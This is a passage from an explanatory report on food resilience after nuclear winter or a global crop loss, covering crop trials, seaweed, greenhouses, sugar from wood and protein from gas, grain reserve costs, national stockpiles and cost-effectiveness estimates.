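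Until 2026, all such estimates came from crop models that nobody had tested against plants grown in this kind of light. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola (a type of rapeseed) and potatoes in growth chambers that simulated an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20°C and about a tenth of full midday sunlight, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, around 60 per cent of today's world average. Canola and potato yields were about equal to their world averages.

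The wheat stems in the chamber for temperate regions collapsed under their own weight, while the canola stayed upright. The researchers recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes of wheat per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would get much less from a flattened field. No existing crop model includes stem collapse, so the models may overestimate temperate cereal harvests.

The good tropical results are encouraging, but they come from only six pots of wheat and one pot each of canola and potato. The chamber was also fairly warm. Manaus in Brazil, Rivers and colleagues' example of a tropical site, averages about 27°C today and would fall to about 14°C under the cooling they assume. ALLFED describes the trial as the first of its kind, but Palta, McCown and colleagues had already tested potatoes, winter wheat and soybeans for the Lawrence Livermore laboratory (*Project report on impact of a simulated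 nuclear winter environment on growth*, 1989).

Seed supply could limit production more than climate. Farmers plant potatoes from tubers and use about 2 tonnes per hectare, around a tenth of an average yield. Planting eight times today's area, as in the model, would take about four-fifths of a year's harvest. Planting only the tropics would take less, but it would still use a large amount of potatoes that people could otherwise eat. García Martínez and colleagues note that farmers might also have to sow grain from the food stores. Farmers would also be growing unfamiliar crops, and much of the seed and expertise would have to come from northern countries. Penn State's proposed seed kits could hold cold-hardy wheat, barley or potatoes as well as maize, according to ScienceBlog.

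### Greenhouses

The greenhouses in these plans are unheated, with wooden or plastic frames under plastic sheeting. In the model, they reduce the cooling in the tropics from 12.5 to 9°C, which raises yields by 44 per cent compared with open fields.

García Martínez and colleagues report an estimate that greenhouses could supply about 30 per cent of the world's food needs after the first year. That figure includes food that would have grown on the same land without them. Rivers and colleagues assume that each country can cover up to 13.3 per cent of its cropland with greenhouses. If this raises yields on the covered land by 44 per cent, the total harvest grows by only about 6 per cent, or more if farmers put the greenhouses on their best land.

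The world had about 1.3 million hectares of greenhouses for food in 2019. To reach 190 million hectares in three years, it would have to build four times that total every month. The capacity of factories that make plastic film would limit construction. Cost would also limit it, since people short of money would buy cheaper food first. Nobody yet knows whether the plastic would block too much of the little light that remained.

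### Seaweed

Seaweed grows on ropes that farmers hang between buoys and anchors, and it tolerates cold water and dim light. García Martínez and colleagues cite a simulation, led by Florian Jehn of ALLFED, in which seaweed output reaches the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's calorie needs within a year. People could not eat nearly that much, because many cannot digest seaweed well and it is high in iodine. Rivers and colleagues therefore cap it at 10 per cent of the calories people eat.

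Existing farms would mostly be in the wrong places, so the model starts with only 10 km². If the seaweed grew by 10 per cent a day, a third of the best rate in the simulation, it would increase 17-fold in a month, and within about three months there would be enough to stock a month's worth of new farms.

Rope is a much harder problem. In the model, seaweed farms expand by 2,100 km² a day, which takes about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day. Rivers and colleagues put actual production in 2016 at 223.5 tonnes a day, so output would have to rise about 300-fold. They say the world makes enough plastic for this, but factories would also have to twist it into rope. As a precedent for fast growth, they cite the seaweed industry in the South China Sea, which grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares (15 km²) in 2011. The daily expansion in the model is 140 times that 2011 area.

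Seaweed farming would still help if rope output rose much less than planned. García Martínez and colleagues report that 250 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year would cover about 10 per cent of human needs, and that yields range from 900 to 3,300 tonnes per km². The farms would therefore cover between 76,000 and 278,000 km². Building them would take one to five months if rope output rose 300-fold, one to four years if it rose 30-fold, and at least 30 years at the 2016 rate.

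ALLFED has tested cheaper materials and found that rope made from denim was strong enough for harvesting. Using denim would widen the supply of fibre, but it would still have to be twisted into rope. ALLFED also built a prototype dryer, because drying accounts for about half the cost of seaweed and would be difficult in a cold, damp climate. In trials, temperature and airflow mattered most. The estimated cost of seaweed is $0.50 per kilogram or less for the first 250 million tonnes a year, most of which would come from warm, shallow water near ports in countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and India.

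### Sugar from wood and protein from natural gas

Two of the five foods can be made without sunlight once a factory has the raw material. Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest. Acid or enzymes can break the chain into ordinary sugar. Paper mills already handle wood in bulk and separate out the cellulose, so engineers could convert them to sugar production faster than they could build new factories.

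García Martínez and colleagues estimate that a day's calories from this sugar would cost $0.43 to $0.91. The world's felled timber and crop residues could together supply about as many calories as humanity needs, so mill capacity would limit production long before the supply of wood did. Rivers and colleagues divide the output among countries according to how much wood pulp each processes, which favours the northern countries whose farmland would freeze.

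Certain bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. Factories feed them gas, oxygen and ammonia in large tanks, then separate and dry them into a protein-rich powder called single-cell protein. Companies already sell it as animal feed. Using all the natural gas the world produces would yield nearly three times the calories people need and 9 to 15 times the protein, so 7 to 11 per cent of the gas would be enough to meet protein needs.

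These factories would take longer than converted paper mills because companies would have to build them from scratch. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that even with fast construction, it would take a few years to meet the world's protein needs. The powder makes much more sense as a source of protein than as a staple, because a day's protein from it would cost $0.15 to $0.25, while a day's calories would cost $1.65 to $2.81. In the model, construction stops after month 33 because a factory that opened later would have too few years of high prices to repay its cost.

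Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2026) propose a factory that makes sugar and protein from alfalfa, clover and similar crops. They estimate that building these factories could meet the world's protein needs in one to two years, at a retail cost of $1 to $2 per person per day. Unlike factories that run on wood or gas, these would need grassland to keep growing.

### Diets and nutrition

Rivers and colleagues count only calories. Sugar from wood provides only calories, so people's health would depend on the mix of foods. Wheat, potatoes, milk and microbial powder would supply most of the protein, and rapeseed much of the fat. Dairy cows fed on grass and straw could produce enough milk to meet about 8.5 per cent of the world's calorie needs. It is uncertain whether Holsteins, the main dairy breed in many regions, could live for long on poor straw without grain.

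Some vitamins can be manufactured. The world makes about 140,000 tonnes of vitamin C a year, or 47 mg per person per day, which is about what an adult needs. Vitamin D is harder to supply, because people make it in their skin from sunlight and plant foods contain almost none. Mushrooms produce vitamin D under ultraviolet lamps, and they would be useful mainly for that reason, since today's mushroom crop supplies only about 0.2 per cent of the world's calorie needs.

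A 2022 study by Alix Pham and colleagues, cited by García Martínez and colleagues, found that a mixture of resilient foods could meet dietary guidelines. However, a later ALLFED study, summarised by JuanGarcia and colleagues, found that the foods available in low-income countries would probably provide too little calcium, iodine and vitamin B12, and recommended adding nutrients to staple foods. Small amounts of seaweed would provide enough iodine. People eating seaweed at the 10 per cent cap might get too much, although boiling and washing it removes some of the iodine.

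### Ten years of food, month by month

Rivers and colleagues put all of this into one model of the world's food system. The model begins with a war in May and covers 120 months of harvests, meat, milk, fish, stored food and the five resilient foods. It calculates when people should eat each food, first to maximise the share of calorie needs met in the worst month. That share is the result for each scenario. If food trade stops, the model does this for each country separately and averages the results by population, capping each country at 100 per cent.

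Without trade, the food-saving measures already described raise the share of needs met from 15 per cent to 29, then 37, then 51 per cent. Xia's team estimated 19 per cent using assumptions similar to those behind the 15 per cent figure. The table shows the results of adding trade and the resilient foods.

| Measures | Needs met if food trade stops | Needs met if food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
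| Less waste, no biofuel after 6 months, no edible feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| The same, with rationing and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| The same, with all five resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Resilient foods add 17 points without trade and 40 points with it. Without trade, each food alone adds 2 to 6 points. Trade more than doubles the total gain because the places that could produce these foods differ from the places that would lack food. Factories would help most in the north, while seaweed, greenhouses and new crops would help most in the tropics.

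Without trade, only 94 per cent of needs are met in the model even in a normal year, after all the measures to save food, so some countries depend on imports whatever the weather. Nigeria has little food in store and a late growing season, and in the model it runs short in the first six months, before the new foods can help much.

Without rationing, people in the model eat all stored food and meat within a year. With rationing, the model can save them for any month of the ten years, and it assigns them to the coldest months. Resilient foods add 17 points with rationing and 11 without it. This is probably because a late harvest of seaweed or sugar cannot improve the worst month if that month falls after the stores run out and before production of the new foods has scaled up.

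The food in store in May would last a little over nine months, after subtracting waste and working stocks. Spread evenly over the first 53 months, when supply is lowest in the scenario with trade, it gives each person about 360 kcal a day, or 17 per cent of needs. Relocated crops add about 350 kcal a day over the same months. Without the stores, supply would drop from 109 per cent of needs to about 92 per cent, so the best result in the study still depends on them.

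These percentages come from the manuscript that Rivers and colleagues submitted. The abstract of the published paper, which appeared in *Global Food Security* in September 2024, has the same conclusions in nearly the same words but no percentages. García Martínez and colleagues repeat the rise from 15 to 51 per cent in their review. They also write that 32 to 85 per cent of people would face famine if trade stopped, "even with various resilient foods". That range matches the manuscript's 68 and 15 per cent subtracted from 100, but the 85 per cent belongs to the scenario with no resilient foods.

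### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The 300-fold rise in rope output is the least plausible number in the study, but without it the result would fall only just short of 100 per cent. Seaweed can supply at most 10 percentage points of the 109 per cent, so if the rope never arrived and nothing replaced the seaweed, the total would be about 99 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the model leaves industry, finance and trade in farm supplies undamaged. JuanGarcia and colleagues summarise ALLFED research estimating that a war between the United States and Russia would directly destroy 3 per cent of the world's industry and cut industrial output by up to 25 per cent as shortages spread. If resilient food production also fell 25 per cent below plan, it would add 30 points instead of 40, and the result would again be about 99 per cent. Without seaweed as well, it would be about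 92 per cent. These figures leave out the damage that the same shortages would do to ordinary harvests. The countries with the most paper mills and chemical engineers are also among the most likely targets.

Loss of trade would do more damage than any of these, cutting the result from 109 to 68 per cent. Governments have banned exports in much milder crises. Rivers and colleagues hope that countries would be more willing to keep exporting if they were confident of producing more food, which is plausible but untested. They also doubt that farmers and fuel companies would give up feed and biofuel within the first 6 to 12 months without laws prepared in advance. In the model, meat and grain can be stored for up to ten years with no limit on warehouse space.

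No one has tried to produce any of these foods at emergency speed. The 109 per cent scenario assumes that governments or others spend $30 million to $300 million on research, pilots and plans before the disaster. ALLFED's own pilots have so far covered rope, drying, crop chambers, toxins in leaf protein and equipment for a world without electricity. None of the pilots it lists tests the rapid conversion of a paper mill or the rapid construction of a protein factory or greenhouses, where delay would do the most harm.

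Eleven of the paper's twelve authors work with ALLFED, which also paid for the study, and they declared no competing interests. ALLFED also raises money for this kind of preparation, and in 2025 it had to halve its budget after its main funder cut back. This doesn't make the results wrong. The researchers published their code, called their scenarios a best case and made some choices that count against their conclusion, such as capping seaweed and setting aside two months of stores. But their most important assumptions, about industry and trade, favour the foods being studied. An outside group could run the same code with industrial output cut and rope production limited to what factories could plausibly make, which would be a better test than arguing about motives.

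### After a loss of electricity and industry

Losing infrastructure would not reduce sunlight, so crops could still grow where they do now. Farmers would have about a year to find replacements for industrial inputs. García Martínez and colleagues suggest planting more land, spreading wood ash, and growing more peas and beans, which take nitrogen from the air. They cite an estimate that cropland could double in less than a year, but clearing land that fast would require construction and forestry machines and the fuel to run them.

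Sugar and protein factories would stop, since both need power and a working chemical industry. Seaweed farming depends less on industry. Korean farmers grew seaweed on bamboo frames in the 1600s, so people could produce some without synthetic rope, though far less than in the model. Grazing and small-boat fishing would also continue, and greenhouses would be usable until their plastic wore out.

Leaf protein is the resilient food that best suits a village without electricity. People crush leaves, heat the juice until the protein curdles, then press and dry the curd. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that crop residues in Nigeria could feed 3.9 to 18.1 million people this way, or at most about 8 per cent of the population. The work is slow, the product tastes bitter and grassy, and some leaves are toxic. ALLFED screened nine common crop residues and concluded that they could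 become a useful food, but called for more safety testing.

Wood could replace some of the missing fuel. ALLFED ran a 2004 Ford Falcon on gas from heated wood chips and got a steady 20 kW of electricity, enough for a small water pump or mill. It also designed a chipper that can cut 3.6 cubic metres of wood in less than a day. Such devices might keep stored grain moving to nearby towns, which would save more people in the first year than any new food.

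A nuclear war could cause darkness and the loss of industry at the same time. García Martínez and colleagues expect that people would then have to rely on saving food and on the simplest ways of producing it. In tropical forests, wild plants might help for a short time. *How would a nuclear winter impact food production?* (Mulhollem 2022) describes a Penn State study that picked 33 promising plants, including konjac, yams and palms, from a list of 247, but few of the 33 tolerate both drought and shade. If surviving harvests covered a fifth of the world's needs and these simple foods another tenth, a nine-month store would last about 13 months.

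## Whether to hold larger reserves

Every plan to feed people after a disaster relies at first on stored food, so the simplest way to improve all of them is to store more. Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, trace the idea to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who in 1976 called it the Genesis Strategy. The name comes from the Bible story in which Joseph has Egypt save grain in seven good years for seven bad ones. Baum and colleagues estimated that the world's existing stores would last four to seven months, within the seasonal range given earlier.

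### What a larger reserve could do

Stored grain is available on the first day of a shortage and needs no new technology. It helps whether the cause is a drought, a war, an eruption or a crop disease. Baum (2018) makes this point about household stockpiles, which are useful even when nobody knows which threat will come. If governments store grain in many parts of a country, people can still reach some of it when trains and trucks stop.

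Larger reserves would help in ordinary years too. According to *International Grain Reserves and Other Instruments to Address Volatility in Grain Markets*, grain prices react sharply to small shocks when world stocks are close to the minimum that trade needs to function.

Adding enough grain to the world's reserves to give everyone 2,100 kcal a day for a year would take about 1,840 million tonnes. After the 5 Tg war that Jägermeyr and colleagues simulated, harvests are on average 10.8 per cent lower over five years. With today's cereal harvest of about 3,000 million tonnes a year, the total loss would be about 1,620 million tonnes, so the added reserve would cover it even if farmers fed their animals as they do now. After a 150 Tg war the same reserve would last little more than a year, but farmers and factories could use that year to start producing other foods.

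Richards estimates that feeding all Americans on protein made from natural gas would take more than 700 large factories, at a cost of about $530 billion. Working with Synonym Bio, a company that plans such plants, Richards estimated that one factory takes 42 to 50 months to build and start up at a normal pace, and perhaps 22 to 29 months in an emergency. If the emergency build took 29 months, the country's September stores would run out about seven months before the factories were ready. Seven months of grain for every American is about 44 million tonnes, which would cost roughly $9 billion at $200 a tonne, less than 2 per cent of the cost of the factories.

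### The cost of a month and of a year

Maize traded at 458.25 US cents a bushel and wheat at 583.50 on 8 December 2026, when Silva (2026) reported on Brazil's emergency purchases in *Brazil Stockpiles Rice and Corn for El Niño*. These prices equal about $180 and $214 a tonne, so $200 is a fair price for a mixture. *Storage costs US$20-46*, from IICA, an agricultural institute for the Americas, cites a storage cost of $20 to $46 a tonne for food reserves in African countries. It does not state a period, and the table treats the figure as a yearly cost.

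| | One more month | One more year |
|---|---|---|
| Grain for 8.2 billion people at 2,100 kcal a day | 153 million tonnes | 1,840 million tonnes |
| Share of one world cereal harvest | 5% | 61% |
| Buying the grain | $31 billion | $370 billion |
| Storing it, per year | $3–7 billion | $37–85 billion |
| Buying it and storing it for 20 years | $90–170 billion | $1.1–2.1 trillion |

China's spending gives a rough check on the storage cost. Its 2025 budget set aside 131.7 billion yuan (about $18 billion) for stockpiling grain, edible oil and other goods. That is about $47 a tonne for the roughly 385 million tonnes of grain that China seems to hold. The state's cost per tonne may be higher, because it owns only part of this grain, or lower, because the budget also pays for other goods.

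The totals in the table are probably too low. Interest at 5 per cent would add $18 billion a year to the cost of the one-year reserve. Grain deteriorates, so reserve managers have to replace it every few years. If they sold a fifth of the stock each year for 20 per cent less than they paid, they would lose another $15 billion a year. They would also be trading about 370 million tonnes a year, more than two-thirds of the present world grain trade. It is unclear whether the storage range includes the cost of building the many new silos the world would need.

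Other estimates are similar. *Research project idea* (Howard 2024), a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that keeping a year's food in store for one person might cost about $10 a year. Howard priced a diet of palm oil, which costs about $73 for a year's calories, and assumed that it could keep for 20 years in cold or oxygen-free storage. (He put the cost for all Americans at $3 billion a year, or 0.05 per cent of US GDP, but $3 billion is closer to 0.01 per cent.) Enough grain to feed one person for a year costs $45 at $200 a tonne. If it also lasted 20 years, the yearly cost including storage would be $7 to $13, so Howard's total is reasonable, although a diet of palm oil is not. One reader pointed out that people who ate only fat would die of protein deficiency. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, replied that storing a year's food for the whole world over 20 years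 would cost around $1 trillion.

Few people have priced a reserve large enough for a severe nuclear winter. Fox News' *What we could eat in a post apocalypse world* reports that Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce thought a catastrophe could require five years of food and that storing so much was not economically feasible. At the prices above, five years of grain would cost $1.8 trillion to buy and another $180 to $420 billion a year to store. The storage would cost less than half of one per cent of the world's yearly economic output. Obtaining the grain would be harder than paying for it, because five years of food is about 9.2 billion tonnes, or three harvests. If governments set aside 5 per cent of every harvest, they would need 12 years to build a one-year reserve and about 60 to build a five-year one.

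Buying food after the disaster would cost far more than buying it now. *Food without sun*, from ALLFED, estimated that in a five-year winter without alternative foods, dry food would rise to about $100 a kilogram, 500 times today's price of grain, and only about 10 per cent of people would survive. At such prices a private grain store should be very profitable, but governments would almost certainly seize the grain or cap its price, so traders have little reason to build one. This is probably the best economic argument for public reserves.

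### Who pays while the reserve grows

Filling a reserve takes food off the market, and people who can barely afford food are hurt first. If governments bought the one-month reserve in a single year, they would remove 5 per cent of the harvest, about as much as the record loss of 1988. By Martin and Anderson's rule, with the same response to prices as in the earlier example, the price of grain would rise by about 25 per cent, about as much as the rise that hurt the household in FAO's example.

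Slower buying does much less harm. Bought over five years, the same reserve would take 1 per cent of each harvest and raise prices by about 5 per cent, or less once farmers planted more. The best time to buy is after record harvests like those of 2025, but governments often buy when a shortage is already in sight. Brazil bought 230,000 tonnes of maize as protection against the current El Niño, enough to feed Brazilians for less than two days, and its first auction for rice fell far short of its target.

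Reserves also have a poor record of controlling prices. The World Bank, summarising a report it wrote with FAO and the World Food Programme, thinks that public reserves can be vital in emergencies, especially for isolated countries and those that depend on imports. However, it warns of their cost and their effect on markets, and expects them to fail if their only aim is stable prices. Traders often store less when they expect the government to sell whenever prices rise, so each tonne of public reserves adds less than a tonne to total stocks. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) reports that many public programmes collected more grain than was needed or useful, which led governments to dismantle them. Grain buffer stocks in developed countries shrank from more than 200 million tonnes in the mid-1980s to less than half that.

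### Reserves compared with other ways of feeding people

Baum and colleagues compare reserves with farming and with "alternative foods", their name for resilient foods. They define a population's resilience as

$$R = \frac{St + Ag + AF}{q\,e_r},$$

where $St$, $Ag$ and $AF$ are the calories from stockpiles, agriculture and alternative foods, $q$ is the number of people and $e_r$ is the energy each of them needs. Everyone can eat as long as $R$ is at least 1. It has to stay there throughout the disaster, because a surplus in the third year is no use to someone who starved in the first.

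They conclude that people should rely on whatever farming remains, then on alternative foods, and on stockpiles only until other production grows. They reject stockpiles as the main answer because of the cost, the effect on people who are hungry now, and the length of a nuclear winter. They write that a decade's supply would be needed after a large war between the United States and Russia. They also advise against maximising food resilience, since the money could be spent on preventing the catastrophe.

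This ranking's weak point is its assumption that alternative foods would arrive roughly on time. Two of the five researchers, Denkenberger and Pearce, developed the proposals for those foods. In the earlier example, a six-month delay raised the stores required by about four months. Covering that delay with grain would take about 640 million tonnes, costing $130 billion to buy and $13 to $30 billion a year to store. Denkenberger would spend a few hundred million dollars preparing the foods before spending anything near those sums on grain, and on cost alone he is clearly right. But pilot projects can fail, and stored grain would still be usable if it had been kept dry.

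The best mixture also depends on the country. Baum and colleagues expect regions with little farmland, wood or gas relative to their population to need larger stockpiles. Denkenberger similarly noted in his reply to Howard that stored food could be particularly valuable to some countries if trade stopped.

### What governments hold in 2026

Several governments, mostly in Europe, are enlarging their reserves. *For Europe, food security becomes national security* (Tellyn, 2026) attributes the change to cyberattacks, warnings of extreme weather and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. *Les greniers du monde* (Doppler and Ader, 2026), a French white paper, describes how Europe's overflowing stores came to seem absurd after the Cold War and governments left supply to the world market, until the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine undermined their confidence in it.

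| Country | Size of the reserve | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 9 months of grain consumption | Paid from a fee, mainly on electricity | Loss of imports or a failed home harvest |
| Switzerland | 3–4 months of staple foods, held by companies | About 10–15 francs per resident a year, including fuel and medicines | Interrupted imports |
| Norway | 3 months of food grain, planned for 2029 | State pays companies to store it | Crisis or war |
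| Sweden | Being built in 2026–28 | 575 million kronor ($60 million) in the 2026 budget | War, or isolation of the north |
| China | Nearly 7 months of wheat and coarse grain use, public and private | 131.7 billion yuan in 2025, with other goods | Steady prices and emergency supply |
| India | At least 41 million tonnes each July | Part of a food subsidy of about 2 trillion rupees a year | Subsidised rations and price support |

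Finland has the largest reserve in the European group. In December 2022 its National Emergency Supply Agency decided to buy another 2.5 months' worth of Finnish oats, wheat and barley because of the world situation, not a grain shortage (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2022). This raised the stockpile from six months' worth to nine (National Emergency Supply Agency, *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed*). The agency uses the oldest grain first. It keeps the storage locations secret, according to Eriksson's *Så länge räcker beredskapslagren* (2026). After a poor harvest in 2021, the government released up to 15,000 tonnes of seed from the reserve for the next spring's sowing (National Emergency Supply Agency, *State emergency stockpiles to release spring cereal and rape seeds for sowing*, 2022).

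An official at the agency wrote in Raivaaja's *Finland is ready for the next crisis* that the reserve should sustain the population for nine months if world supply chains collapsed or home production failed. However, the nine months refer to normal grain consumption, and grain is only part of the Finnish diet. Norway's planned reserve of 82,500 tonnes equals three months of the grain that Norwegians eat, but it would supply 5.6 million people with 2,100 kcal a day for only 24 days. If Finns eat grain at a similar rate, their nine-month reserve would provide full rations for about ten weeks.

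Sweden is building emergency grain stocks first in its four northernmost counties, which have very little grain storage (UkrAgroConsult, *Sweden securing emergency grain stocks*) and which a conflict could cut off from the rest of the country (Miller Magazine, *Sweden launches first grain stockpiles under total defense plan*, 2025). In Norway, an official commission chaired by former health minister Bent Høie reported on 6 November 2026 that the food system was underprepared for major crises and war (Teige, *Norway's Food Test*, 2026).

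The European Commission published its Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025 and a stockpiling strategy that July. The stockpiling strategy aims to coordinate national reserves of food, fuel, medicines and other essentials, but it does not set a common quantity of grain. Finland's system has become a possible model for the EU, according to *Finland's strategic reserves model sets an example for Europe in crisis preparedness* (Hivert, 2026).

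Asian governments use their much larger stocks every year to supply and steady the market. Global Times' *China moves to strengthen food security across grain supply chain in 2026-2030* (2026) reports that China plans to build more modern grain storage by 2030, but gives no tonnage. India's July minimum would cover about ten months of its free rations, or about six and a half weeks of full rations for the whole population. Roberts's *The Grain Is There. The World's Hungry Can't Reach It* (2026) estimates that India holds most of the world's spare rice and may need it at home if El Niño damages its crops. Bangladesh's public stock reached a record 2.4 million tonnes in July 2026, according to BSS's *Bangladesh's food grain stock reaches record 2.39 million tonnes* (2026). That would feed its people for about three weeks.

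None of these governments sized its reserve for a worldwide loss of harvests. Finland comes closest because it plans for the failure of its own crops, but the stated purpose of its reserve is to cover either that or a collapse of trade. A severe nuclear winter would bring both, for years. Finland may be starting to plan for longer crises. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Lessons from Ukraine for Finland's Security of Supply* (2026) discusses how a society can keep working through a crisis that lasts for years, though it deals with a military crisis.

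### Britain's Cold War stockpile

Britain kept food specifically for the aftermath of a nuclear war. Subterranea Britannica's *Strategic Food Stockpile* lists the contents in the 1980s as flour, sugar, yeast, sweet biscuits and fat. The agriculture ministry replaced the flour every four or five years and expected the fat to last 20. After an attack, regional officials would have released the food to emergency feeding centres, which were to serve about 1,200 kcal per person a day.

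The ministry never published the total, but the press put it at 200,000 tons. The depot at Rattlesden in Suffolk held about 2,900 tons, and 67 depots of that size would have held a little over 190,000. That is roughly a week's calories for the 58 million people then living in Britain. In East Anglia the flour would have made about five loaves per person.

Officials planned the stockpile to last only until normal supplies returned, which made sense if bombs had destroyed ports and bakeries but farming could soon resume. It would have been nearly useless in a nuclear winter, which scientists first described in the 1980s, when the stockpile was already decades old. The government had disposed of all of it by the end of 1995. Subterranea Britannica doubts that it was ever good value and suggests that inertia may have kept it going.

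### Food at home

Most governments ask households to store several days' worth of food. *Map shows countries urging residents to stockpile food as France issues warning* (McFall, 2026) lists 72 hours in France, Britain, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands and Canada, about a week in Sweden and Norway, and up to ten days in Germany. Finland also asks for only 72 hours, despite its many silos (Lahti, 2026, *In Finland, emergency preparedness starts with three essentials*). In the United States, official guidance recommends several days' supplies, but Vice President JD Vance told Fox News in November 2026 that Americans had no need to stockpile (Tellyn).

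If everyone in the world held ten days of food, the total would equal about 50 million tonnes of grain, a third of the one-month reserve in the cost table. This would do little against a lost harvest but would help much more in a blackout, when shops could not restock, and it would give officials more than a week to organise rationing before anyone ran out. The food would have to keep without electricity. In November 2026, a supermarket in Sjöbo, Sweden, had to throw away its frozen food after hackers raised the temperature of its freezers to 50°C.

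Some households store far more. Baum and colleagues note that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints advises its members to build up as much as a year's supply. At a shop price of $1 a kilogram, enough rice or flour for one person for a year costs about $210. White rice keeps for several years if it stays dry, so a family that eats its oldest rice first and replaces it wastes almost nothing. Wheat and beans in sealed cans can last about 30 years, but a year's supply for one person costs roughly $700 and takes up half a cubic metre. Spread over 30 years, that is about $23 a year, two or three times the cost of keeping grain in public silos. Neither diet is nutritionally complete, and whole wheat needs a mill.

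For someone living on $3 a day, $210 is 70 days' income. Even in Norway, one of the world's richest countries, many people store less than the much smaller amounts the government recommends. *The Cost of Being Ready* (Teige, 2026) reports a Norwegian Consumer Council survey of 1,507 adults, in which 18 per cent had stored the recommended 20 litres of water per person and 45 per cent had stored none. Young people and those with tight budgets were especially likely to have too little. A policy that relied on household storage would therefore leave out many of the people a price rise would hurt most, unless governments gave them the food.

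## How these scenarios shape priorities for reducing catastrophic risk

A government that pays for grain silos or seaweed trials has less to spend on vaccines or arms control. To compare such choices, analysts estimate how many deaths each would prevent on average, counting the many futures in which the catastrophe never happens. For a preparation that stays useful for several years, the expected number of lives saved per dollar is

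$$E = \frac{p\,H\,a\,L}{C}$$

Here $p$ is the yearly probability of the event, $H$ the number of deaths it would cause, $a$ the share of those deaths the preparation would prevent, $L$ the number of years the preparation stays useful, and $C$ its cost.

### How likely the events are

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study for the US government by the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate that a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, has a 0.0067 per cent chance of happening each year, or about one in 15,000. They expect an asteroid or comet 3 km across to hit Earth about once in 10 million years, and one 300 m across about once in 100,000 years. Interpolating between these figures gives about one impact in a million years for an object 1 km across. The eruption and impact estimates are both based on physical evidence from geological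 deposits, craters and telescope surveys.

The usual figure for nuclear war, about 1 per cent a year, has no such evidence behind it. One source is a 2013 study by Anthony Barrett and colleagues of how the United States or Russia might launch weapons after a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to coincide, and got a range of 0.02 to 7 per cent a year. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, fitted a probability distribution to that range and lowered it to allow for the years without such a war. After $n$ quiet years, the average is

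$$\bar p = \frac{0.61}{30.8 + n}.$$

This estimate starts at 2 per cent and falls to 0.8 per cent after the 47 years from 1975 to 2022. It covers only war by mistake between the United States and Russia, not deliberate attacks or wars involving China.

The 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 are evidence against the highest estimates of its annual chance, but they do little to narrow the rest of the range. If the true chance were 3 per cent a year, the world would have had an 8 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long. At 1 per cent a year it would have had a 44 per cent chance, and at 0.1 per cent a 92 per cent chance.

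Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war over the whole century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They also list forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which nuclear specialists gave an 8 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and forecasters with strong track records gave 4 per cent, or about 0.1 and 0.05 per cent a year. These forecasts are lower partly because the institute counted only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which many nuclear wars would not.

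| Event | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Sudden loss of about 10% of world crops | 0.9–3% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | About 1%, with estimates from 0.02% to 7% |
| Supereruption | 0.0067%, often rounded to 0.01% |
| Impact of an object 1 km across | About 0.0001% |
| Impact of an object 3 km across | About 0.00001% |

The range for a 10 per cent crop loss comes from the two models in Denkenberger and colleagues' 2022 paper, which cites a British government estimate of about a 1 per cent chance a year of extreme weather on several continents.

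### One calculation with two sets of inputs

The table applies the formula to food preparations made before a war between the United States and Russia. The calculation also requires the chance that such a war would cause a severe nuclear winter. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, so the figures used here are illustrative, as are those for the share of deaths prevented.

| | Middling inputs | Cautious inputs |
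|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of the war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it causes a severe nuclear winter | 20% | 5% |
| Famine deaths if it does | 5 billion | 2 billion |
| **Expected famine deaths per year** | **10 million** | **100,000** |
| Share of deaths that preparation prevents | 3% | 0.5% |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 20 | 10 |
| Cost | $100 million | $300 million |
| **Cost per expected life saved** | **$17** | **$60,000** |

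Each input differs by at most a factor of ten between the columns, but the results differ by a factor of 3,600. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that saving a life through good global health programmes costs $900 to $7,000. By comparison, preparing for nuclear famine looks extremely cost-effective in the first column and a poor use of money in the second.

With mid-range inputs, the same method gives a 0.2 per cent annual chance of a severe nuclear winter, 30 times the chance of a supereruption. The two would be equally likely if only one full-scale nuclear war in 150 put enough soot into the stratosphere to cause such a winter. The case for preparing for a loss of sunlight therefore depends heavily on disputed evidence about how much soot burning cities would send up, though the same preparations would help after an eruption or impact.

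Smaller crop losses matter because they are more likely. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2016) estimated that a 10 per cent loss could kill about 500 million people, mostly because the poor could not afford food. With a 1 per cent chance of such a loss each year, expected deaths are 5 million a year, half the figure for severe nuclear winter in the first column. The estimate of 500 million looks high, given that the loss of just over 5.5 per cent in 1988 caused no world famine. But even with a tenth as many deaths, these events would rank well ahead of supereruptions.

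With inputs this uncertain, an assessor might pay for research before paying for food. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017) adapts a standard decision-analysis tool to this choice. The tool compares the expected results of the best decision people could make now with those of the decisions they would make if they knew the truth first. The difference is the most that research could be worth, so research that would not change anyone's decision is worth nothing by this measure. Better data on smoke could easily change the decision on whether to build a trillion-dollar grain reserve, but might not change the decision to spend the first $10 million on food pilots.

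### Whether losing agriculture would end humanity

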